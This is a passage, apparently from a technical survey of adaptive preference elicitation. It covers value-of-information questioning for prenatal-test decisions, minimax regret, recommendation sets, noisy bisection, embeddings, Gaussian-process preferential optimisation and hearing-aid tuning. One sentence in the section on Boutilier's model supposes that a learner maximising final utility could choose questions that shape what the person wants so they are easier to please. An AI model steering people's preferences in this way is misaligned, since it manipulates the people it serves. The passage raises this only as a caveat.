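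The researchers also checked how well estimates from the first few answers predicted the later ones. The predictions were correct almost exactly 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, which confirmed that the questions were balanced. Someone clicking at random would produce the same result, so efficient questioning removes the evidence that would show whether a person has a preference at all. To get that evidence, a researcher has to ask some questions whose answers the model can already predict, or repeat earlier questions.

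### Asking only what the decision needs

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the value criterion to prenatal testing. The tests available at the time could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate test raised it more. Whether to have a test depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome, and the model had 108 outcomes. Clinicians often avoided asking about these preferences by assuming the same utilities for everyone, and so recommended a test for all women over 35.

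The usual way to measure such utilities is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks whether the person would rather have a given outcome for sure or take a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, and this p is the utility of the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure takes many questions per outcome, and people find the ones near the point of indifference hardest. Chajewska and colleagues also cite research showing that the measured utility depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values of p, as one would expect if people partly construct these utilities as they answer.

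Their algorithm starts from a prior based on other women's utilities. It asks one gamble question at a time, choosing the outcome and value of p with the highest expected value of information. There are infinitely many values of p, but only a few need checking. The expected utility of each course of action, plotted against the utility of one outcome, is a straight line. The most valuable question is always whether the utility lies above or below a point where two of these lines cross, which is where two courses of action are equally good. The algorithm stops when the expected loss from acting on its current beliefs falls below a threshold.

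The researchers tested it on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, learning the prior from four fifths of them and computing the others' answers from their utilities. With a looser threshold, it took an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. With a tighter threshold, it took an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The first question was typically 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, so it should have been easy to answer.

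So few questions were enough because most of the utilities hardly affected the decision. The test treated the utilities of different outcomes as unrelated, so three answers could give information about at most three outcomes, and the learner assumed population averages for the other 105 or more. This works well on average, but the worst loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold. The simulated answers contained no errors and came from utilities that an earlier interview had put into numbers. The experiment shows that the algorithm can quickly recover a good decision from those numbers, but not that a woman facing the decision would give the same answers.

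### Looking more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm considers only the next question, and Boutilier constructed an example in which this fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes highly (utility 0.9 to 1) and the other four little (0 to 0.1), but the learner does not know which two the user prefers. For each of the six neighbouring pairs, one decision gives an even chance of either outcome. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8.

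Without asking anything, the learner should choose the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75 on average. If it learns that the user loves outcome 1, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725. If it learns that the user does not love outcome 1, four pairs are possible and every gamble is worth less. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has an expected value of zero and the learner asks nothing. But two or three error-free answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility by 0.20, to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, which would reduce that gain by only about 0.05.

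Maximising information about the whole utility function also goes wrong here. Asking whether the safe outcome is worth more than 0.75 yields 1 bit, because both answers are equally likely, while asking whether the user loves outcome 1 yields 0.918 bits. The learner could keep halving the range for the safe outcome forever, gaining one bit per question, without affecting the decision. It does much better if it measures only its uncertainty about which pair the user loves. Information gain can therefore work well for decisions, and can even avoid the stalling problem, if the designer chooses the right quantity for the learner to seek information about.

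Boutilier's own solution was to treat the whole interview as one decision problem, of a kind called a partially observable Markov decision process. At each point the learner can either make its final recommendation or pay to ask another question. If P is its current belief and P_y its belief after answer y, the value of being in state P is, leaving aside a discount for delay,

$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_x \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(x;\theta)\big],\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,V(P_y)\Big]\Big\},$$

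where c(q) is the cost of the question. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of every question that might follow it.

The equation is very hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier approximated V in advance, which took hours of computing even with four outcomes. The program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. However, the approximation was rough, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

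The model also assumes that asking questions does not change what the person wants. Boutilier lists preferences that change over time as a problem for future work. One could let θ change in response to a question, but a learner that maximised final utility might then choose the questions that made the person easiest to please.

### Doing without probabilities

All of these methods except the polyhedral one start from an explicit prior. If no data on similar people exist, a designer may not want to invent one. The main alternative is minimax regret, which keeps only the set W of parameters consistent with the answers so far. The maximum regret of recommending x is the most that the person could lose by it:

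$$\mathrm{MR}(x) = \max_{\theta\in W}\;\max_{x'}\;\big[u(x';\theta)-u(x;\theta)\big].$$

The learner recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose that A is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 and B between 0.1 and 0.8. Choosing A could leave the person 0.3 worse off than choosing B, and choosing B could leave them 0.5 worse off than choosing A, so the learner recommends A. If it first asks whether B is worth more than 0.55, it can recommend an option at most 0.05 worse than the best, whatever the answer.

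In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared ways of choosing gamble questions that quickly reduce this worst case. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied the criterion to products with many possible configurations. The learner can give a guarantee without data on how common each taste is, but it ignores a lot of information. In the example, it would still recommend A if 99% of people valued B at 0.8.

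The main weakness is that one wrong answer can rule out the person's true parameter and lead to a terrible recommendation. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) points this out and offers a compromise, since Bayesian methods tolerate errors but take much more computation. For each candidate θ, the method counts how many of the person's answers would be mistakes if that candidate were correct, and it keeps the candidates with the fewest. If people err with probability ρ, a wrong candidate that disagrees with the true θ on K questions has on average K(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes than the true one. With a 10% error rate and ten such questions, the average difference is eight mistakes, so the method seldom prefers the wrong candidate.

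### Good options as good questions

A shopping website has to decide whether to show products the customer will probably like or products that will reveal the customer's taste. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, showed that, under certain conditions, the same set of products is best for both.

Suppose that 60% of diners like spicy food and 40% like mild food. A hot curry is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, a slightly milder curry is worth 9 and 1, and a plain risotto is worth 0 and 10. The two curries have the highest expected utilities, 6 and 5.8. But showing both curries is worth only 6.4 on average, because diners who like mild food get almost nothing from either. Showing the hot curry and the risotto is worth 10, because every diner finds a dish worth 10 to them.

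Asking diners to choose between the hot curry and the risotto is also an excellent question, because the choice reveals which group they belong to. If diners never made errors, asking them to choose between the two curries would work equally well. But if they choose according to the logistic model, they pick the dish they like less 27% of the time when the two differ by one point in utility. The question about the curries has an expected value of about 1.3, compared with almost 4 for the hot curry and the risotto.

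The proof for error-free answers is short once one has the right operation. Take any set S of k options and imagine showing it as a question. For each possible choice, find the option that the learner would then recommend, and collect these into a new set T(S). Viappiani and Boutilier prove that T(S) is worth at least as much as a recommendation as S is worth as a question. Let R(S) be the value of S as a recommendation, meaning the expected utility of the option the person picks from it. Let Q(S) be its value as a question, meaning the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer. If S* is the best recommendation set, then for any other set S

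$$Q(S^*) \;\ge\; R(S^*) \;\ge\; R(T(S)) \;\ge\; Q(S).$$

The first step holds because the learner can always recommend whatever the person just picked. The second holds because S* is the best recommendation set, and the third is the result about T. So no other set is a better question than S*.

The result concerns only the value of the next answer, so it does not solve Boutilier's problem with the ring. It holds exactly if people make no errors, and also if they pick each inferior option with a small constant probability, provided that a set may contain duplicates or fewer than k options. Under the logistic model, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question, though Viappiani and Boutilier found the gap small in practice. All these response models assume that an option's utility does not depend on what else is on display. A shopper who picks the medium pillow because it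 is in the middle violates this assumption, and the learner will misinterpret the choice.

Where the conditions hold, a website does not need a separate interview, and the customer can stop at any time with good options on the screen. This also helps customers with little experience, who can compare things they might want. A program can also start with any set, apply the operation T repeatedly, and stop when the set no longer changes. With 506 products, this took 0.05 seconds, while an exact search for the best question took two weeks. The final set may not be the best one, so the researchers tried several ways of choosing the starting set.

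### Large catalogues

Online catalogues can have millions of items, and a million items make about 500 billion pairs. Even applying T once requires the program to evaluate every item. Vendrov and colleagues limit this work by having the program search over hypothetical items first. Each real item is a point in a space of features. The program starts with two arbitrary points in that space and moves them in whichever direction raises the expected value of the question. When it can't improve them further, it applies T once to replace them with real items. With a million books and 500 samples from the belief about the user, the fastest version took about a second per question. A simpler method that builds the set one item at a time took 4.3 seconds for pairs and 17.6 for sets of five.

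In experiments with simulated users, the new method's questions were not always better than those of other methods. On artificial data, it needed five questions to reach a level of accuracy that other fast methods reached in seven. On a set of 1,682 films, it needed six, the same as an exhaustive search for the most valuable pair. A much cruder rule, which draws two plausible users at random from the learner's beliefs and shows the favourite film of each, needed only five. The exhaustive search did best for the first two questions and then lost its lead, which Vendrov and colleagues attribute to looking only one question ahead.

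*Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) dropped the posterior over θ. It trained neural networks on past conversations to predict, from the questions and answers so far, how the user will answer the next question and how satisfied the user will be with the final recommendation. The expected value of information can be calculated from these two predictions alone. In tests with films and music, the method matched or beat Bayesian versions with the same amount of search, and was usually faster. It could also plan several questions ahead by sampling possible conversations, which took less computation than checking every question but led to somewhat worse recommendations.

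A learner of this kind need not assume that the answers reflect a fixed preference. If people's answers depend on what came before, a network could in principle learn the pattern from real conversations. But the experiments could not test this, because the simulated users had fixed preferences and the network that made the best predictions ignores the order of the questions.

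## 1963 to 2019: comparisons over a continuous range of options

The volume of a hearing aid or the amount of sugar in a recipe can take any value in a range. A learner therefore cannot score every pair of options, as it could in principle with a finite list, and has to construct the pairs it shows. This is easy when there is only one setting to adjust and the person never makes errors, because each answer can halve the range that contains the person's ideal setting. The solution for people who sometimes answer wrongly came from telecommunications.

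### Bisection when some answers are wrong

Horstein (1963), in *Sequential transmission using noiseless feedback*, studied a sender whose line to a receiver sometimes flips a bit, but who can see exactly what arrived. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes Horstein's scheme for sending a number, θ. The receiver keeps a probability distribution over θ, and each bit indicates whether θ is above or below the median of that distribution. In preference elicitation, the person acts as the sender, and a wrong answer corresponds to a flipped bit. The person does not have to know θ as a number. If their liking falls off equally on both sides of θ, their answer to "40 or 60?" indicates whether θ is above or below 50.

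*Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the update for the case where each answer is correct with probability p, whatever the question. The learner asks about the median, then multiplies the probability density by 2p on the side the answer favours and by 2(1 − p) on the other side. If people are right 80% of the time, these factors are 1.6 and 0.4.

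On a dial that runs from 0 to 100, with a flat prior, the learner first asks about 50. If the answer is "above", the upper half of the dial now has 80% of the probability, and the median moves to 68.75. If the answer there is "below", the stretch from 50 to 68.75 has 48% of the probability, the part below 50 has 32%, and the part above 68.75 has 20%. The median is now 57.0. If the answer is "below" again, the probability of the lower half rises to 51%, and the next question is about 48.8. Ordinary bisection would have ruled out everything below 50 after the first answer, so it could not have gone back to check that range.

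Each of these answers provides 0.278 bits on average. The actual amount varies, because "above" followed by "above" would have removed 0.80 bits in total, while "above" followed by "below" removed only 0.32. But no choice of question can raise the average. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and some of that entropy comes from the errors. Even if the learner knew θ, it could not predict when the person would slip. With an error rate of ε, this leaves at most

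$$C = 1 - h(\varepsilon), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits per answer about θ. Engineers call C the capacity of the channel. It falls to zero with 50% errors, when the answers are no better than coin tosses.

Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, proved that asking about the median achieves this maximum every time, and that no other strategy leaves a lower expected entropy after any given number of questions. They also found an equally good strategy that doesn't adapt to the answers, but it uses questions such as whether θ is in either the second or the fourth quarter of the dial. These questions could be put to a computer, but a person can't answer them by comparing two settings.

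Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, turned to the reliability of the final estimate. Their method divides the range into small intervals and is, according to *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise* (2016), a version of Horstein's. If there are n intervals and the learner may pick the wrong one with probability δ, the expected number of answers is at most

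$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\log_2 n+\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}+\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With 100 intervals, 20% errors and a 5% risk of a wrong result, this comes to about 47 answers. Dividing the 6.64 bits needed to specify one of 100 intervals by C gives only 24, so many of the 47 answers are needed for confidence in the result.

A fixed error rate is not realistic for matters of taste, because people find it harder to choose when both settings are about equally far from their ideal. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where errors become far more common close to the true value. Frazier and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question until one answer is clearly ahead. The estimate then improves exponentially with the number of different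 questions, but the number of repetitions grows without limit as the questions approach θ. When every repetition is counted, the error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of answers, so ten times the precision takes more than a hundred times as many answers.

Repeating a question also helps only if the errors are independent, and a person who remembers their previous answer will give it again. It is often better to accept a setting that is close enough. Gretta and Price designed a search for any point where the answers are nearly evenly split. In a simulation with a billion positions, bisection with repeated questions needed 2.3 times as many answers as this search.

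### Many dials

Suppose that a person's ideal is a combination of d dials, and the learner must locate each to within 1% of its range. With a flat prior, there are 100 equally likely positions per dial and 100ᵈ combinations, so the learner needs

$$\log_2 100^d = d\log_2 100 \approx 6.64\,d$$

bits. Since no yes-or-no answer provides more than one bit, it needs at least 6.64d answers. If people make errors, the minimum is 6.64d/C:

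| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers, one dial | Fewest answers, ten dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 67 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 13 | 126 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 24 | 239 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 36 | 353 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 229 | 2,288 |

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, derived a similar limit on the average error of an estimate. For a flat prior on ranges of length 1, the mean squared error after i answers, summed over the dials, is at least

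$$\frac{d\,2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}.$$

Halving the typical error therefore takes at least d more answers. With ten dials, twenty perfect answers leave a typical error of at least 6% of the range on each dial.

Reaching these limits is harder with many dials than with one. Bisection relies on ordering all possible values of θ, and combinations of settings have no such order. As *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) points out, Horstein's procedure therefore does not carry over directly. A comparison still divides the space in two, at least for someone who prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal. On a map, the boundary is the line halfway between the two options, and with more dimensions it is a plane. But many different boundaries can cut the space in half, so the learner has to choose the direction of the cut as well as its position.

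### Putting the options on a map

The count of 6.64 bits applies to each dimension in which preferences vary, and there may be far fewer dimensions than dials. Researchers can look for these dimensions by asking many people which items are similar, then placing the items on a map, called an embedding, so that similar ones are close together. A new person's taste is a point on the map, and they like the items near it best.

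Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how much a map of the items reduces the information needed to rank them all. A hundred items can be ranked in 100! orders, so specifying one order takes about 525 bits. If the items are points on a flat map and people rank them by distance from their ideal point, only about 12 million orders are possible, and specifying one takes about 23.5 bits. In general, n items in d dimensions allow roughly n²ᵈ orders, so the number of bits grows with d log n instead of n log n.

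Their algorithm goes through the items one at a time and compares each new item with the earlier ones. Each answer places the person's ideal point on one side of a boundary, so together the answers confine it to a small region. If the boundary between two items doesn't cross this region, the earlier answers already determine which one the person prefers, and the algorithm skips the question. Most questions soon become unnecessary, and the average number asked is at most a constant times d log n.

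Random questions are much less efficient. With 100 items on a flat map, the answers to a random half of the 4,950 pairs determine the full ranking at most a quarter of the time. Jamieson and Nowak compare their approach to an eye test, in which an optician can find one prescription among millions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?" because they know how the lenses relate to one another.

The basic algorithm requires the map to be correct and every answer to be consistent with it. Jamieson and Nowak also give a version that tolerates some errors, but Canal and colleagues built errors into the choice of questions itself. In their model,

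$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\left(\|\theta-B\|^2-\|\theta-A\|^2\right)}},$$

where the terms in the exponent are squared distances on the map and k sets how reliable the answers are.

Which pairs are best depends on how k varies. Suppose k is always 5 and θ is 0.1 units from the boundary. The person picks the nearer item 73% of the time if the items are 1 unit apart, but only 55% of the time if they are 0.2 units apart, so the learner should show very different items. In a second version of the model, reliability depends only on how far θ is from the boundary. In a third, k falls as the items become more different, because people may find it harder to compare a soup with a cake than with another soup. Researchers need data to find out which version describes people best.

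Calculating the expected information gain of every pair takes a lot of computation, so Canal and colleagues developed two shortcuts that use a sample of possible ideal points. The first looks for a boundary that makes both answers equally likely and cuts across the direction in which the learner is most uncertain. The second takes less computation and puts the boundary through the average of the sample.

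The researchers tested these methods on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 similarity judgments. In simulations with 80 questions and four dimensions, both shortcuts did about as well as maximising information gain directly, and clearly better than random questions or two earlier methods, including one based on Jamieson and Nowak's. The methods ranked the same when the simulated users made errors of a different kind from those in the model.

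Random questions beat both earlier methods when the learner analysed the answers with the full statistical model, so some of the improvement came from interpreting the answers properly rather than from choosing better questions. The simulated users were also designed to have ideal points on the map. If a real person avoids an ingredient for reasons that do not show up in judgments of similarity, no point on the map can represent that person's preferences, and no number of answers will reveal the aversion.

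### When choosing one question at a time is optimal

In Boutilier's ring of outcomes, a learner that looked only one question ahead asked nothing and missed a much better decision. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) gives conditions under which looking one question ahead is the best strategy for reducing entropy. In its model, as in conjoint analysis, θ is a list of weights for an option's features, and it determines the true answer to each question. The person may give a different answer, with a probability that depends only on the true answer. For example, they might give the true answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, however close the options are.

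Let s be the learner's probability that A is the true answer. If people make errors at the same rate ε for both options, the expected information gain is

$$h\big(s(1-\varepsilon)+(1-s)\varepsilon\big)-h(\varepsilon).$$

With 10% errors, the formula gives 0.531 bits when s is 50%, 0.456 when it is 70% and 0.211 when it is 90%. Earlier questions affect the result only through s. If the learner can always find a question with an even split, it gains the maximum every time, so it has no reason to accept less information now to ask a better question later.

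If the learner can construct any options it likes, some comparison will split the probability evenly. A comparison divides the possible weights with a plane, whose angle depends on how the two options differ. If one side holds 70% of the probability, turning the plane through 180 degrees swaps the sides and leaves that side with 30%. The learner can turn the plane smoothly, so the share must pass through 50%. A finite catalogue may contain no pair that gives close to an even split. However, the information lost grows roughly with the square of the distance from an even split, so a large and varied catalogue does almost as well.

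The result also depends on the kind of errors people make. If they make errors more often when A is the true answer than when B is, the best split is uneven, and sometimes no pair of options can produce it. If errors become more common as options get closer in utility, as in the logistic model, an even split is not enough, because some evenly split questions provide much more information than others. Looking one question ahead may still work well in these cases, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

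Low entropy is not always what the designer needs, either. Learning one dial's setting to within a ten-thousandth of its range and nothing about another's takes 13.3 bits, the same as learning both to within a hundredth. For two dimensions, Jedynak and colleagues changed the objective to rule out such lopsided results. The shortcuts of Canal and colleagues also discourage them, because each question targets the direction with the most uncertainty.

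Pallone and colleagues compared their entropy method with one that tries to minimise errors in predicting a person's later choices. In simulations of readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers, the two methods performed about equally well on both measures. The entropy method needs much less computation because it does not have to consider every question that might come later. It could search 149 papers with the computation the other method needs to search 15.

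The simulations also showed a danger in using entropy to decide how many options to show. When errors were frequent, pairs still worked but questions with three options revealed nothing about the simulated readers' preferences, even though more options always provide more information in theory. Real people may also make more errors when they face more options, which the model does not account for. Pallone and colleagues therefore advise designers to set the number of options by some other method.

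### If there is no ideal to find

All these guarantees assume that θ exists and stays the same throughout the interview, that errors are independent, and that the designer knows how often errors occur. These assumptions fail when someone gets used to a sound while comparing settings.

When a question asks whether a person's ideal lies above or below the learner's median estimate, the learner considers both answers equally likely. As in conjoint analysis, the answers therefore cannot reveal that someone is responding at random. After 24 answers chosen by coin toss, a learner that assumes 20% of answers are wrong will on average be as certain as if it had located a real ideal to within 1% of the range.

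Adding questions with predictable answers would expose the coin tosser, but it could take many of them. Someone with a preference and a 20% error rate gives the expected answer 80% of the time, and a coin gives it 50% of the time. If the learner asked 25 such questions, as many as the search itself took, and required at least 17 expected answers, it would misclassify about 5% of people with a preference and about 5% of coin tossers. If people rarely make errors when the options are very different, a few easy comparisons are enough.

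### Utility functions of unknown shape

Ideal-point and weighted-sum models both make strong assumptions about what people like. Someone might enjoy very dark chocolate and very sweet chocolate but nothing in between. In 2005, Chu and Ghahramani proposed treating the whole utility function f as unknown, with a Gaussian process as its prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the utilities at any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated. Usually, the closer the options, the higher the correlation.

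The correlations let the learner estimate the utilities of options it has never shown the person. Suppose that the utilities of A, B and C each have mean 0 and variance 1. C is close to A, so their utilities have a correlation of 0.8, and B's utility is uncorrelated with both. Under a probit response model, the person chooses A over B with probability Φ(f(A) − f(B)). If the person chooses A, the expected utility of A rises to 0.46 and that of B falls to −0.46. The expected utility of C also rises, to 0.37, although the person was never shown C.

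The model still assumes that one function determines all of a person's choices, and the kernel sets how smooth this function is likely to be. If the kernel favors functions that change slowly from one setting to the next, the learner may miss a narrow peak in the person's liking. The learner can estimate the smoothness from the answers, but that takes more questions.

Measuring information is a problem here, because a function has infinitely many values and its entropy is not well defined. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the second form of expected information gain, which needs only the entropy of the answer. For a comparison of A and B, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of f(A) − f(B) in the learner's current beliefs, which the method approximates as normal. The expected information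 gain is then approximately

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right)-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+c^2)}\right),\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04 .$$

The two terms have the same meaning as before, with f in place of θ. When μ = 0, the learner cannot predict the person's answer. If σ² is 0.1, the learner is fairly sure that the person is almost indifferent, and the question provides 0.04 bits. If σ² is 4, the person probably has a clear preference, but the learner does not know which option they prefer, and the question provides 0.54 bits. If σ² is still 4 but μ = 3, the learner can already guess the answer, and the question provides 0.25 bits.

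Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it favours questions for which the plausible functions give confident but conflicting predictions. With most kernels, the formula's value changes smoothly as the options change, so a program can gradually adjust both options to make the question as informative as possible, without needing a list of options. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) evaluates the method on people's moral preferences.

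### Finding the best option

Learning the whole utility function can waste questions on settings that are clearly worse than the best one so far. A learner can instead seek information only about where the maximum of f lies, but bits still do not measure how much utility a mistake would lose. If two settings are clearly better than the rest and differ by 0.01 units of utility, finding out which is better can provide a full bit about the location of the maximum while raising the expected utility of the recommendation by only 0.005.

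Another approach is to look for an option that improves on the best so far. If f⁺ is the utility of that option, the expected improvement from x is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^{+},\,0)\big].$$

Suppose f⁺ is 5. A setting with an expected utility of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.22. A setting with an expected utility of 4 but a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, because its utility might be much higher than 5 and the person can reject the setting if it is lower.

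Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh used this rule in *Active preference learning with discrete choice data* (2007), one of the first examples of what researchers now call preferential Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation is a way to find the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements, and in the preferential version each measurement is a comparison. In their experiment, people searched for settings that would make a computer-generated object match a target image. They saw two images at a time and picked the one closer to the target. With this rule, they finished in about half as many rounds as when the program chose the images it was most uncertain about. These results come from real people, but the target image gave them all an ideal before the first question.

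For groups, the best choice of questions also depends on the goal. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, wanted to choose whom to ask next in order to rank options by their appeal to a whole population. The standard information criterion was not a good choice for this on artificial data. They proposed considering the difference in appeal between each pair of options, and choosing respondents to reduce the uncertainty about the least certain difference.

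*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) placed the Gaussian process on pairs of options instead of single ones, and looked for the option with the highest average chance of beating a rival. Such a model can in principle represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single utility function can do. But it has more to learn, because every option has a separate relationship with every other.

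Expected improvement has a weakness when the learner sees only comparisons, because the learner never observes the utility of the best option so far. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proved that a common version of the rule can fail to find the best option however many questions the learner asks. The paper proposed extending Viappiani and Boutilier's recommendation sets, which also serve as good questions, to a continuous range of options. With this method, under suitable conditions, the learner's recommendation approaches the best option as the number of answers grows.

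Recent work has tried to make these methods fast enough to use with people, since updating a Gaussian process after every comparison can be slow and users do not like to wait. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network in advance on many optimisation problems, so that it could choose new pairs almost immediately. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods and often more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 work on language models also trains the questioner before the interview begins.

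*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets people comment in their own words instead of only choosing between options. A language model converts the comments into estimates of utility, and an ordinary Bayesian optimiser uses these to choose what to try next. The method did better than standard optimisation methods when feedback was scarce. A comment such as "too sharp, but I like the warmth" can point to several changes at once, but the method depends on people being able to explain what they like.

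## 2014 to 2021: tuning devices whose users cannot describe the setting they want

Hearing-aid wearers have to put a sound into words, and the clinician has to work out what the words mean. Nielsen (2015) argues in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments* that a lot gets lost in these two steps. New users also accept poor settings without complaint because they assume that the professional knows how a hearing aid should sound. In this doctoral thesis, written in collaboration with the hearing-aid maker Widex, Nielsen had wearers compare settings instead of describing sounds. The system modeled each wearer's utility function with a Gaussian process and, within 10 to 20 rounds, found settings of up to four parameters that individual users significantly preferred.

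There was already some evidence that wearers have individual preferences. Heskes, Dijkstra and Kates (2011) used comparisons of sound quality by 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with hearing loss. The sentences they heard had three kinds of distortion, at eight levels each. Their model predicted the answers of people with hearing loss significantly better when it learned about each person individually, which would not have helped if these listeners had answered at random.

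Four parameters are few for a hearing aid, and a Gaussian process works poorly with many more. Its main assumption is that similar settings have similar utilities, so the learner has to test a setting in every neighbourhood. If each parameter has only three distinct zones, there are 81 neighbourhoods with four parameters and 177,147 with eleven.

### A preference with a single peak

*A parametric approach to Bayesian optimization with pairwise comparisons* (Cox and de Vries, 2017) proposed a much stronger assumption, that utility has one peak and falls steadily in every direction away from it. The paper considered three shapes for the utility function, a bell, a parabola and a cone. With a bell, all settings far from the peak are about equally bad, so a comparison reveals little about whether the peak is far away. With a parabola or a cone, utility keeps falling with distance, so one answer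 makes the peak unlikely to be in a large part of the space, including areas nowhere near the two settings that the person heard.

The cone is the utility function

$$u(x;\theta,\Lambda) = -\sqrt{(x-\theta)^{T}\Lambda\,(x-\theta)} = -\sqrt{\sum_d \lambda_d\,(x_d-\theta_d)^2}.$$

Here x and θ are combinations of settings, with every dial scaled from 0 to 1, and Λ contains a sensitivity λ for each dial. If λ is 100 for treble and 4 for bass, moving the treble a tenth of its range away from the ideal lowers utility by 1, and moving the bass by the same amount lowers it by 0.2.

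Cox and de Vries tested the cone on a single dial, in 50 simulated runs of 40 comparisons each. The cone clearly beat a Gaussian process, even when the true utility function was a bell, so the model can tolerate a somewhat wrong shape, at least on one dial with one peak. They also warned that strong assumptions can lead to "fast convergence to the wrong solution". Suppose someone likes a treble setting of 0.1, likes 0.9 even more and dislikes everything in between. If they choose 0.1 over 0.5, a learner that assumes a cone will conclude that the ideal is below 0.3 and may never play them 0.9. Cox and de Vries suggested combining the cone with more flexible models.

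Cox and de Vries also wrote the 2021 paper that adopted the cone, with Ignatenko and one other researcher. Λ has a separate sensitivity for each dial and no terms linking them, so the best treble setting is the same whatever the bass. But the paper's introduction describes device settings as interconnected, with a complicated relationship to the sound, so the model leaves out one of the difficulties that motivated it.

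### From predicting answers to choosing questions

Ignatenko and colleagues treat the person and the learner, which they call the agent, as two systems that react to each other. The agent chooses a pair of settings based on everything that has happened so far, and the person's answer depends on that pair and on θ and Λ. Because the agent never observes θ, it cannot check its estimate of θ directly, but it can measure how well it predicts the person's answers.

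This makes the task a problem in universal prediction, the branch of information theory that deals with predicting data from an unknown source. If the agent gives probability Q(r) to an answer r and that answer occurs, its loss is −log₂ Q(r) bits. An agent that always predicts 50% loses 1 bit per answer. If the person chooses A 90% of the time, an agent that knew this would lose 0.469 bits on average. The first agent loses an extra 0.531 bits per answer because it doesn't know this probability. In general, the average extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) between the true probabilities P and the predicted ones Q.

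The agent does not know which P is true, so it averages the extra loss over possible people, giving each a weight w. With θ standing for everything unknown about the person, including the sensitivities, the average splits into two parts:

$$\int w(\theta)\,D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q)\,d\theta \;=\; I_w(r;\theta) + D(Q_w\,\|\,Q), \qquad Q_w=\int w(\theta)\,P_\theta\,d\theta .$$

The last part disappears if Q equals Q_w, so the best prediction is the weighted average of what each possible person would answer. The remaining loss is I_w, the mutual information between the answer and θ. No predictor can avoid it without knowing more about the person.

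That is the "min" in the maximin argument. The "max" is over the weights, chosen to make this unavoidable loss as large as possible, and the result is the capacity of the channel from the person to the agent. Finding those weights is impractical, so Ignatenko and colleagues use the posterior instead, relying on a theorem that Q_w is still close to the best predictor for most of the people to whom w gives weight. They then maximise over questions, choosing the pair for which even the best predictor has the largest expected loss from not knowing θ.

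The result is the expected information gain that Lindley proposed in 1956, so the argument does not lead to different questions. It does give the score a second meaning, as the number of bits by which the agent's predictions fall short of those of an agent that knew the person. Ignatenko and colleagues average this over the questions asked so far and call it remaining system uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{RSU}_n=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n} I(r_l;\theta\mid\text{earlier questions and answers}).$$

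They propose it as a way to monitor progress when nobody knows the true θ.

### The loop

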